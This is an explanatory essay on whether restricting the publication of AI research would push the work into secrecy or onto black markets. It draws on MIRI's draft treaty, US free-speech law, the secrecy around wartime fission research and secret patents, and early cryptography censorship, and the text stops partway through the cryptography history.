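# Would restricting the publication of AI research create a black market or drive the work into secrecy?

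## What the objection says, and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence developed as an open field, in which researchers publish their methods and anyone may copy them. A publication restraint is any norm, rule or law that delays, limits or forbids publishing research results. Supporters of such restraints on AI research worry that published methods also reach fraudsters, hostile states, and companies racing to build systems that nobody can control. The usual objection is that researchers would continue the work in closed laboratories, in hiding, in another country or through illicit trade, and everyone else would know less about what they were doing.

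### How AI research becomes public

An AI result usually comes out in pieces. The researchers post a preprint, a paper that hasn't yet been peer-reviewed, on an open server where anyone can read it immediately. They also submit the paper to one of the field's big annual conferences, which are as prestigious in computer science as journals are in other fields. Some groups also release the code that runs the method, and some release the model weights too, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without understanding how its makers trained it.

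Publishing an insight, code or model weights helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where people can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have found it themselves. Publication helps these people most. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had fallen just short of it. Code helps weaker groups, since a strong group could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who lack the money to train a model. Restricting weights therefore affects different people than restricting ideas. Weights are an artefact, a finished product that works without its maker, like a drug or an exploit (code that breaks into a computer through a software flaw). An idea or method is useful only to someone with the ability to apply it.

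The mildest restrictions are voluntary. An author can hold a paper back for some months, or publish the result without the code. A conference can ask for a statement of possible harms before it accepts a paper, a funder can attach conditions to a grant, and an employer can refuse permission to publish, as some AI companies do. Governments can go further by requiring export licences, imposing secrecy orders on patents, classifying research (which makes unauthorised disclosure an offence), or banning the research altogether. The stricter the restriction, the more a researcher risks by ignoring it, and the more reason they have to hide their work.

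### The strictest proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty at the far end of this range. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building such a system with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The draft is on the book's website.

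*Article VIII* defines five kinds of Restricted Research: better methods for creating frontier models (the most capable ones), where they improve capability or efficiency; training across scattered machines or on consumer hardware; approaches to AI other than machine learning; advances in manufacturing AI chips; and the design of faster or more efficient chips. A Research Controls division, inside a new International Superintelligence Agency, classifies this work as either Controlled Research, which may continue under monitoring, or Banned Research, which is prohibited throughout member states and which no member may "assist, encourage, or share". The forms of sharing that the draft prohibits include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The division can also change the categories as conditions change, so a researcher's work could become restricted or banned even if its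 subject stays the same.

The duties in that article fall on governments, which must then bind their own citizens. Under *Article IX*, each member state sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to being restricted, penalises those who break the restrictions, and runs a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. International inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors inside organisations that look risky, including former AI companies. The notes to the article suggest that states might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

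Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to make limits on chips last without them. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out MIRI's fuller version of the plan. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave runs below 10²² alone. Clusters of more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to be kept in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²². But better algorithms have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, the number falls a hundredfold in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and an unmonitored cluster could then do in a week what took two years at the start. A single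 idea can also save as much as several ordinary advances. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

The MIRI draft bans certain research as well as its publication. A scientist could obey an ordinary publication rule and keep working without publishing, but under the draft the work itself would be illegal.

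### What American courts would probably do

In the United States, the First Amendment is an obstacle to much of this. US courts presume that a prior restraint, a legal order that forbids speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that a court would consider classifying AI research a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a test that a general appeal to national security does not meet. The test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from printing a classified Defense Department study.

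Only one court has directly considered research that US law treats as secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 a federal district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that supposedly contained the recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court, after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter on the same subject. The government could at least point to what hydrogen bombs do. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, they saw no comparable demonstration of danger from AI, and no clear precedent for restraining speech over a speculative danger, even an existential one.

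Mark and Scher separate ideas from artefacts much as the technical analysis does. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and teach them, but probably not weights, which instruct a machine and express nothing to a human reader. The nearest precedent, litigation in the 1990s over Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, does not bind future courts. A licensing scheme for the release of models would be easier to defend in court than classification, provided that it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and that the government had to justify any refusal. Scher is also the first-named author of MIRI's treaty paper, and both he and Mark think classification is a sound policy, so their doubts about its chances in court run against their own preference and deserve some trust.

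If they are right, the American rules most likely to last would cover weights and model releases. Research papers would stay legal to publish, and ideas would be withheld only if researchers, funders or employers chose to withhold them. Nobody would need to hide from those limits as they would from the police.

### The objection

In the 2023 debate over a pause in AI development, critics were already claiming that a ban would drive AI research underground. They assumed that only some Western countries would adopt a pause, and predicted that illegal laboratories would form inside those countries and rent training hardware abroad to escape notice. They also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to move to laboratories elsewhere, or work for them remotely. Governments outside the pause would try to attract the investment, and enforcement would get harder every year as hardware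 grew cheaper. Several of these predictions reflect a worry that the work would pass to people and governments that took less care over safety.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, offers a more guarded version of the objection. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, is not against every delay. On many of his assumptions, the best course for people now alive is to move fast towards the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also lists ways a real pause might misfire. Development could continue elsewhere, "driven underground" or in the hands of less scrupulous actors and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could move the work from civilian to military hands, with less transparency. Parties to an international agreement could cheat through covert programmes. The campaign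 for a pause could advertise how much the technology matters. Bostrom says he is only listing possibilities, and he gives no probabilities.

Some supporters of a pause reply that such a list only describes pauses that failed. That is true, but it does little to answer the objection, because anyone who proposes a policy has to consider how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did.

The word "underground" is the weaker point in the objection because it covers both closed and clandestine research. Closed research is lawful work whose results stay inside a company or a state. Research is clandestine when it breaks a rule and the people doing it hide it from those who enforce the rule. Restricting publication alone naturally leads to closed research, because a laboratory can comply and keep working. Research becomes clandestine only if a rule bans the work itself or the private sharing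 it depends on. Scientists' silence under a publication rule is therefore very weak evidence of whether they would have broken a criminal law.

The prediction also depends on two probabilities. A ban may make a hidden project less likely to exist, because recruits, chips and money become harder to find, but more likely to finish first if it does exist, because its open competitors have stopped. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a ban there is a 50% chance that a serious hidden project exists and a 2% chance that such a project would finish first, which gives 1% overall. If a ban cuts the first probability to 10% and raises the second to 20%, the overall chance doubles to 2%. If the second rises only to 5%, the overall chance falls to 0.5%. The objection is correct only if the overall chance rises, and an anecdote about one secret laboratory cannot establish that.

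A related objection is that restraint achieves nothing even if everybody obeys, because the knowledge gets out anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the chance that someone would have got the knowledge even if it had not been published. An attacker, in their account, might discover it independently, learn it from other attackers, or read it in a paper by a different group. They think authors should disregard the last route when deciding whether to publish, because if every author argues that somebody else will publish anyway, everybody publishes. Authors should instead ask what decision would be right for the whole field. A rule that binds the whole field closes that route, but attackers could still discover the knowledge independently or share it through whatever private networks they can maintain.

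### Two replies, with numbers

*Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defends a ban against this objection. It concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might start an underground network to share results. But it argues that most people avoid seriously angering police forces and intelligence agencies, so a law against publishing clever new algorithms "would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". It adds that the authorities could deal with the rest, who would also lose most of their funding.

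The 99.9% figure is hedged with "perhaps" and has no data behind it, but we can still work out what it would imply. Suppose 100,000 people in the world could do the forbidden research. If one in a thousand ignored the law, there would be 100 holdouts. The 100,000 is a generous assumption. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, which would mean between a handful and several dozen holdouts.

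Whether 100 holdouts is a small number depends on who they are. The notes to *Article IX* cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, who headed Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence. He estimated that there were fewer than 150 people to whom he would give the enormous computing budget that a frontier model requires. If the law deters everybody equally, the 100 holdouts are a random sample, the expected number of Luan's 150 among them is 0.15, and the chance of including at least one is about 14%. But if the holdouts come from the top of the field, because those people have the richest employers, the strongest convictions, or a government that wants them to continue, all 100 could be among Luan's 150.

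| Share deterred | Left out of 100,000 | Of Luan's 150, if the law deters all alike | Of Luan's 150, if the top people hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.15 | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 15 | 150 |

A hundredfold error in the number of holdouts (from the first row to the last) raises the third column from 0.15 to 15. Changing who holds out, but not how many, raises it from 0.15 to 100. The 99.9% claim is therefore less interesting than the question of who holds out. A good test would look at which scientists kept working under past restraints, and for whom.

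Luan's figure is limited to people he would trust with an enormous budget, and even the best of them could not train a frontier model without the chips that such a budget buys. Developing a new algorithm can take fewer resources. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors.

Some people who favour a ban make the bolder reply that they would be glad to see AI research go underground, because it would be slow there. Thousands of researchers now read each other's work within days, and each breakthrough builds on the one before. A hidden group that cannot share its results would have to make every step by itself.

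A toy model shows how much the delay from isolation depends on the number of breakthroughs needed. Suppose each of the 100 holdouts, working alone, would make a breakthrough once in fifty years on average, and that sharing wastes no effort. If they can all talk to each other, they make two breakthroughs a year and reach the fifth after about two and a half years. If none of them can, the first to make all five will typically need almost sixty years. But if only one breakthrough is missing, isolation causes no delay, because one of the hundred will find it after about six months in either case. Nobody knows which situation the world is in. *Why a research ban?* says only this about how many breakthroughs remain before AI systems can do AI research themselves: "It could be one breakthrough. It could be five."

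In the model, each holdout also works alone, but hundreds of people can share everything inside a state programme or a large company's closed laboratory. Isolation slows a small cell far more than a laboratory of that size, so the reply works best against clandestine research by individuals and worst against covert state projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement might fail because of countries that stay outside it or covert state-backed projects in countries that have joined, and they find it hard to predict how well verification would work.

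### What might happen to restricted work

After a restraint takes effect, the work it covers can have at least six outcomes, which may differ from person to person. The table lists each outcome with the traces an investigator might hope to find.

| Outcome | What happens | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Researchers drop the topic | Former authors publish on other subjects; later archives show no hidden work |
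| Closed research | Lawful work continues inside a company or a state, unpublished | Papers stop while hiring, spending and products keep growing |
| Clandestine research | People break the rule and hide the work | Informers, raids, accidents, confessions, results that the open literature cannot explain |
| Black market | People trade a restricted thing illegally | Prices, repeat sellers, seizures, prosecutions |
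| Relocation | The work moves to a country or institution that the rule does not reach | New addresses on papers; new laboratories abroad |
| Open defiance | Researchers publish in breach of the restraint, often as protest | The publication itself |

Relocation depends mostly on how many countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimated that a pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Those estimates are for building frontier models. Ideas are easier to move across borders than data centres, so a national rule about papers might fail sooner.

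A restraint can also alert outsiders to what is important, a side effect that none of these outcomes captures. Bostrom's worry about a campaign that advertises the technology is an example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a relevant exchange. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. The example shows that a competitor wants the technology, but not that calls for a ban prompted its interest. Showing that would require something like an internal memo listing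 the foreign restraint, or a sudden halt in foreign publications, as a reason to start.

### Why a black market is a special case

A black market is illegal trade in a restricted thing. In a grey market, the trade is legal or tolerated but not open. Both need a buyer who will pay and a good that the seller can hand over, and research ideas are hard to sell this way. A buyer cannot judge an unpublished algorithm without seeing it, and has little reason to pay after seeing it. The seller cannot take it back, and the first buyer can resell it at no cost. The idea is also often of little use without the person who had it, because much of what makes a method work is left out of the write-up.

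An artefact, such as an exploit or a model's weights, has few of these problems. The seller can prove its quality before handing it over, by running the exploit on a target machine or by letting the buyer question the model while the weights stay on the seller's computer. The buyer needs only enough expertise to use it.

The motives differ too. A scientist's usual reward is public credit, such as priority for a discovery, citations, invitations and the next job. Circulating results secretly earns almost none of that credit, which is a reason to expect that scientists under a ban would drop a topic, or defy the ban publicly, before they sold results privately. Money becomes a motive when an employer wants the work and pays a researcher to do it. Where no law forbids the work, this is an ordinary job in closed research, and under a national ban it may be an ordinary job abroad.

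If this reasoning holds, illicit markets should exist for exploits, drugs and model weights, but be rare or absent for theorems and training methods. An active illegal trade in pure research results, with prices and repeat customers, would be strong evidence against it.

### Telling the outcomes apart

The hardest outcomes to tell apart are abandonment, closed research and successful clandestine research, because papers on the topic stop appearing in all three. Tracking the people who used to publish on it can help. They have probably stopped the research if they now publish on other subjects with the same modest budgets, but probably not if they stop publishing and join a company that keeps hiring and improving its products. Archives provide the best evidence, but they may open only decades later. An investigator can also look for results that nobody should have if the restrictions were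 being followed. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, because a novel algorithm in one of them would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

Companies keep secrets for profit and armies for military advantage, whether or not there is a rule about publication. To blame a restraint for secrecy, one has to show that secrecy grew when the restraint arrived, and ideally that it did not grow in a similar field without one.

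Successful concealment is bound to be undercounted, because a secret project enters the record only if someone discovers it. If investigators find three secret laboratories, the total could be four, if they catch three in four, or sixty, if they catch one in twenty, and the three discoveries would look the same either way. The discovered projects also aren't typical. Projects come to light because they are careless or large, or because somebody gets hurt or falls out with a colleague, so the known cases probably make secret research look clumsier than it is. Open defiance is overrepresented in the record, because every instance is public.

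Court records can show few prosecutions even when many people break the rules. Mark and Scher point out that to prosecute a leak of classified research, the government may have to reveal more of the research at trial, so officials often deal with leaks administratively or informally.

A critic still cannot treat a lack of evidence as proof that secret research is flourishing. If finding a secret laboratory and finding no evidence of one both supported the objection, nothing could count against it. It would be strong evidence against the objection if archives opened after a restraint ended and held no secret results, or if former members of a field said, under promise of anonymity, that they had simply moved on to something else. A defender of restraint would also have to take seriously a series of independent discoveries that all turned out, years later, to have been made earlier in secret.

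## Nuclear fission and secret patents in the Second World War

Physicists began hiding nuclear research before any government asked them to. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus by bombarding it with neutrons. By March 1939 experiments indicated that each split, or fission, released two or three more neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Many physicists realised that such a reaction could be used in a bomb. Some of those working in America, refugees from Germany, Hungary and Italy, feared that the Nazis would build one first.

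### The physicists' own censorship

In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University in New York, began asking colleagues not to publish their fission results. *Security Classification of Information*, a history Quist wrote for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the proposal that most American and British fission researchers came to favour. Authors would submit their papers as usual, so that the submission date proved who had been first, but ask the journal to delay printing them. This let scientists withhold their results without losing credit for them, as they normally would. The editors of the main journals agreed.

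The plan still failed in 1939. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work, did not join, and his group published its own neutron measurements that spring. Accounts often say that he refused, but Quist blames "communication difficulties" and adds that not all American physicists saw a need for secrecy. Anyone who withheld a paper risked the French publishing the same results first.

The American government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939, but the committee had no interest in controlling information. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on a meeting suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

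Some physicists had already started withholding results. Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940. Probably the most important withheld result was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on using a reactor to make a new bomb material, later called plutonium. Shortly afterwards the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley group's report on the neighbouring element neptunium. The report contained a clue to the same idea, and the British embassy protested.

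In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit finally set up a working system for withholding sensitive fission papers. A committee under the National Research Council reviewed papers before publication, sent the sensitive ones to a short list of researchers, and promised to publish them later under their original dates. The system was still voluntary, and it began eighteen months before the United States entered the war. By then Germany was overrunning France, so American authors had much less reason to fear that the French would publish first.

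### Did the missing carbon paper mislead Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. The Americans chose graphite and had a working reactor in December 1942. The Germans chose heavy water, could not get enough of it, and never built a working reactor.

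Quist connects this to the withheld carbon paper. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and gave up on graphite, and he thinks their programme might have gone very differently had they seen the American result. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also treats the German measurement as a turning point. In January 1941 Walther Bothe of Heidelberg measured neutrons spreading only about 35 centimetres through his graphite, instead of the correct 50 or so, and concluded that graphite was unsuitable.

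Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give good reasons to doubt this account, which would make the physicists' silence one of the most successful publication restraints in history. For *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, they translated the German reports and recalculated both sides' results with modern data.

Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as a cross-section, measured here in millibarns (mb), and a moderator needs a low one. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson obtained a value of 3.0 mb at Columbia in April 1940 and kept it secret. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value in his first report on reactors, which he wrote for the German army in December 1939. Park and colleagues think Fermi and Anderson's figure came from an experimental error and happened to be close to the true value. The American paper would have given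 the Germans experimental support for a number they already had.

Bothe tested Heisenberg's prediction. He measured 9.2 mb for the best graphite that Siemens could supply, then burned some of it to measure the impurities and found that those in the ash accounted for only 1.7 mb. That left 7.5 mb for the carbon itself, far above the prediction and close to the highest value at which a reactor could work, according to another German physicist's calculation. But the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon, and much of the boron had escaped during burning. Fermi also burned graphite that month and was puzzled to find less boron in the ash than he expected.

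| Graphite | Absorption as measured in wartime (mb) | Corrected absorption (mb) | Impurities, as boron equivalent (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, an ordinary American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, from purer Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for Fermi's reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | n/a | 3.2 | 0 |

By the corrected figures, impurities accounted for more than half of the absorption in the Siemens graphite. A published American value might have led Bothe to suspect this. But Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found the boron within months without one, and in February 1942 a German army review acknowledged the impurities and judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The German army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them,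 so its secrecy may have done as much as Szilard's to preserve the mistake.

Germany lacked the right coke, the fuel residue from which manufacturers make graphite. Imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry badly needed the coke that remained. The Americans only just managed to get suitable graphite themselves. In February 1941 Szilard still thought other moderators looked more promising. The breakthrough came when two physicists visited a small Pennsylvania company that had found an unusually pure local coke. The government then commandeered the largest graphite manufacturer to supply 250 tons.

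A Siemens manager did tell Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. That would not have been enough to build a reactor, though, and according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, Germany could not have mounted an industrial effort on the American scale. The withheld paper might have saved the Germans some confusion, but it probably would not have enabled them to build a reactor.

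### Flerov notices the silence

Withholding papers also left a clue that secret research was under way. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, two Soviet physicists, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and the Americans published no response. In 1942 Flerov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, obtained some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary profile, he saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet research.

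Flerov was right, but Moscow had other sources. According to Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in a British minister's office, had been copying secret documents on atomic research since the summer of 1941, when Moscow sent out a questionnaire on the subject. Coldspur is a personal research site, so its dates may be unreliable. If they are correct, Soviet intelligence was asking about the bomb before Flerov wrote. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

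Soviet physicists hadn't needed the halt in publication to make them think of a bomb either. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, was already urging military use of atomic energy in February 1941, relying mostly on papers published abroad.

Flerov's letter probably mattered more as persuasion than as information. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet bomb project's leader, recalled that the lack of any American reaction to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes him from a book by the American weapons physicist Herbert York. A spy's report might have been planted, but the missing papers were independent evidence that it was true. Unlike stolen documents, they could not show anyone how to build a bomb. The Soviet project would very likely have gone ahead without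 the letter, but the case shows that a sudden halt to publication in a busy field can alert a competent outsider.

### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

American fission research continued in secret, on an enormous scale. A new civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee, took over the uranium work in June 1940, and the army took charge two years later with what became the Manhattan Project. Physicists could work on fission legally, with far more money than a university could offer, provided they kept the work secret.

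They also had to accept compartmentalisation, the rule that each person receives only the information needed for their own task. Quist traces this rule to the civilian scientists who ran the committee and wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret, although generals usually get the blame for it.

Szilard, who had started the censorship, came to think its compartmentalisation was a disaster. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had stopped the Americans from realising in 1940 that they could separate enough of the rare, light form of uranium for a bomb. They learned this from the British in mid-1941. Without the delay, he said, they would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He disliked the rules and could not know how the war would have gone, but open publication would normally prevent the kind of missed connection he described.

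He also described people breaking the rules. Colleagues from other sites dropped into his office and told him things he was not supposed to know. At least two scientists deliberately passed on news of a navy pilot plant for enriching uranium, which led to a full-sized plant at Oak Ridge. This clandestine sharing was meant to help their employer's project, while the spies who reported to Moscow broke the same rules for a rival state.

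### Restricted Data and an outsider's hydrogen bomb

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the two too hard to separate. The final Act instead created a broad category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

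Information in this category is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Act forbids people to communicate Restricted Data to anyone unauthorised to receive it, but doesn't forbid them to create it. In principle, a physicist working at home could produce notes that they lack the clearance to keep.

Private parties usually did as the government asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies were doing private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, under government permits. They stopped when the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to.

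The exception was the 1979 case over *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote it, had no security clearance and worked from public material and interviews. The government's decision to sue is fairly good evidence that he had come close to the real design. The publication of a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, ended the case, but Hansen wrote it after months of publicity, so it was not an independent test of whether an outsider could work out the design.

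Morland's case is a limited test of whether outsiders can reconstruct a secret. He was working 27 years after the first hydrogen bomb test, so he knew that a solution existed, which the original designers did not. He also only had to explain the design. Building a hydrogen bomb would have required an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, which he and his magazine had no means of making.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

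Inventors outside the nuclear programme faced secrecy too. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret for as long as officials thought necessary. The order suspended the application and could not be appealed. From 1941 a violation could bring two years in prison and a 10,000-dollar fine. The army recorded 11,182 orders by mid-June 1945, affecting roughly one in every 25 patent applications filed during the war. At the peak, they covered more than half of the filings in radar and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear inventions. Two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

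In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross used this episode to measure how secrecy affects later invention. He used the mass release of secret patents in 1945, which meant that an invention filed in 1940 might stay secret for five years, but one filed in early 1945 for only a few months. Simply comparing secret patents with others would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the important ones, which later patents cited more often anyway. Gross compared patents within the same technical class and filing year, and separately tracked 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy and cleared.

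Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than cleared ones ever to be cited by a later patent, while those filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely. The difference between the two years is about 13 points, and on average 86% of all such patents were cited. The gap appeared in inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, so the secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work but not permanently prevented it. Gross found no detectable effect for government research contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with suppliers, or for the sample as a whole.

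Companies also moved away from the affected fields. His model implies that a company whose wartime filings in a field all came under secrecy orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a similar company with hardly any filings under such orders. For companies with few pre-war patents, the difference was 67 points.

The orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view. Gross tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. In other patents and in books, use of the secret patents' words jumped in 1945. About a tenth of the ordinary new chemical terms appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, but almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. These tests can only detect leaks into print, so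 they would miss spying.

In August 1945, officials met to plan the removal of the wartime orders and discussed a possible peacetime policy. Some worried that such a policy would drive invention "underground", meaning that companies would stop applying for patents and keep their inventions to themselves, which is legal. Patent records cannot show whether companies did this or invented less. Gross leans towards less invention, because small companies reacted most and a switch to trade secrets should have been more visible in large ones. The study is also limited because patents did not print citations until 1947, the orders were not issued at random, and it leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents, where secrecy lasted longest.

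### Why nobody built a private bomb

Restricted nuclear research mostly became closed research, although some companies abandoned a line of work, spies passed secrets to Moscow, and *The Progressive* tried to defy the restrictions openly. There is no known case of private citizens secretly developing an atomic bomb. Mark and Scher, who see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, suggest that nuclear secrecy may have worked, since there has been no widely publicised report of a bomb outside state hands.

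Scarce materials explain most of that absence. Fermi's reactor needed hundreds of tons of graphite, which only a government order could procure, and enriching uranium required industrial plants. A private group with perfect blueprints would still have lacked the fissile material for a bomb, and would have had trouble hiding a factory to produce it. A state can obtain the materials and hide the factories, as the Soviet Union later did for a secret biological weapons programme. Most physicists who wanted to work on fission also had a lawful employer, so they had little reason to hide.

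Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. If the comparison is fair, the nuclear record is encouraging for controls on chips but much less so for controls on algorithms, because an outsider without any fissile material could still work out much of the hydrogen bomb's design.

The four centrifuge companies are a better test of whether people would obey restrictions than the fact that nobody built a private bomb. They already had the skills and were doing the research, and a centrifuge laboratory is far easier to hide than a reactor, yet they stopped when asked. But the government had issued their permits and knew who they were, and a company with other business has a lot to lose by defying the government. Their compliance doesn't show what a determined individual, unknown to the authorities, would have done.

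## Cryptography from the 1970s to 2000

Publication is harder to restrain in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, than in nuclear physics, because inventing a new code takes little more than mathematics and a computer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, had almost no domestic competition in the field until the mid-1970s, when university researchers began publishing.

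### What the researchers found, and why the NSA minded

In older codes the sender and receiver share a secret key, which they must first exchange by a safe route. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that anyone might be tapping.

Two people can work through a toy version with small numbers. They openly agree on 5 and 23. The first secretly picks 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The second secretly picks 3, does the same with 5³ and sends 10. The first then raises 10 to the power 7, the second raises 17 to the power 3, and after dividing by 23 both have a remainder of 14, a number neither of them sent. An eavesdropper would have to work back from 17 or 10 to the secret powers, which is easy here but impractical on ordinary computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

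In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a full system in which each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another for reading them. About 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

Wallerstein lists the government's worries in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a history he wrote for the American national academies. Published research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes that the NSA could not break, show them that their existing codes were weak, or help them break American ones. The United States still used some equipment from shortly after the Second World War and was designing codes to last until 2030, so a single published discovery could cause trouble for decades. But American companies were also starting to depend on electronic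 communications, and too much secrecy would leave them unprotected.

### Threats, secrecy orders and grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that summer, denied that the NSA had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

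Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's alumni magazine, describes how the letter affected Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. The university's lawyer thought publishing was legal, but told Hellman that if a court found him guilty, Stanford could not go to jail for him. The students still wanted to give their talks, but after speaking to their families they let Hellman present for them while they stood on the stage. The government took no action. Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him, because a list of forbidden topics would have indicated what the agency cared about.

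The Patent Office could still order inventions kept secret, now under a 1951 act. In 1978 it issued such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device, and to three engineers in Seattle who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he explained his invention to anyone but federal agents. After protests and wide press coverage, the office withdrew his order in June, about two months after issuing it, and the engineers' order in October. Wartime inventors had waited up to five years for their orders to be lifted. The office later issued an order to three Israeli researchers who had already presented their result at conferences. According to *Zero Knowledge*, an account of the affair, the NSA apparently helped them overturn it.

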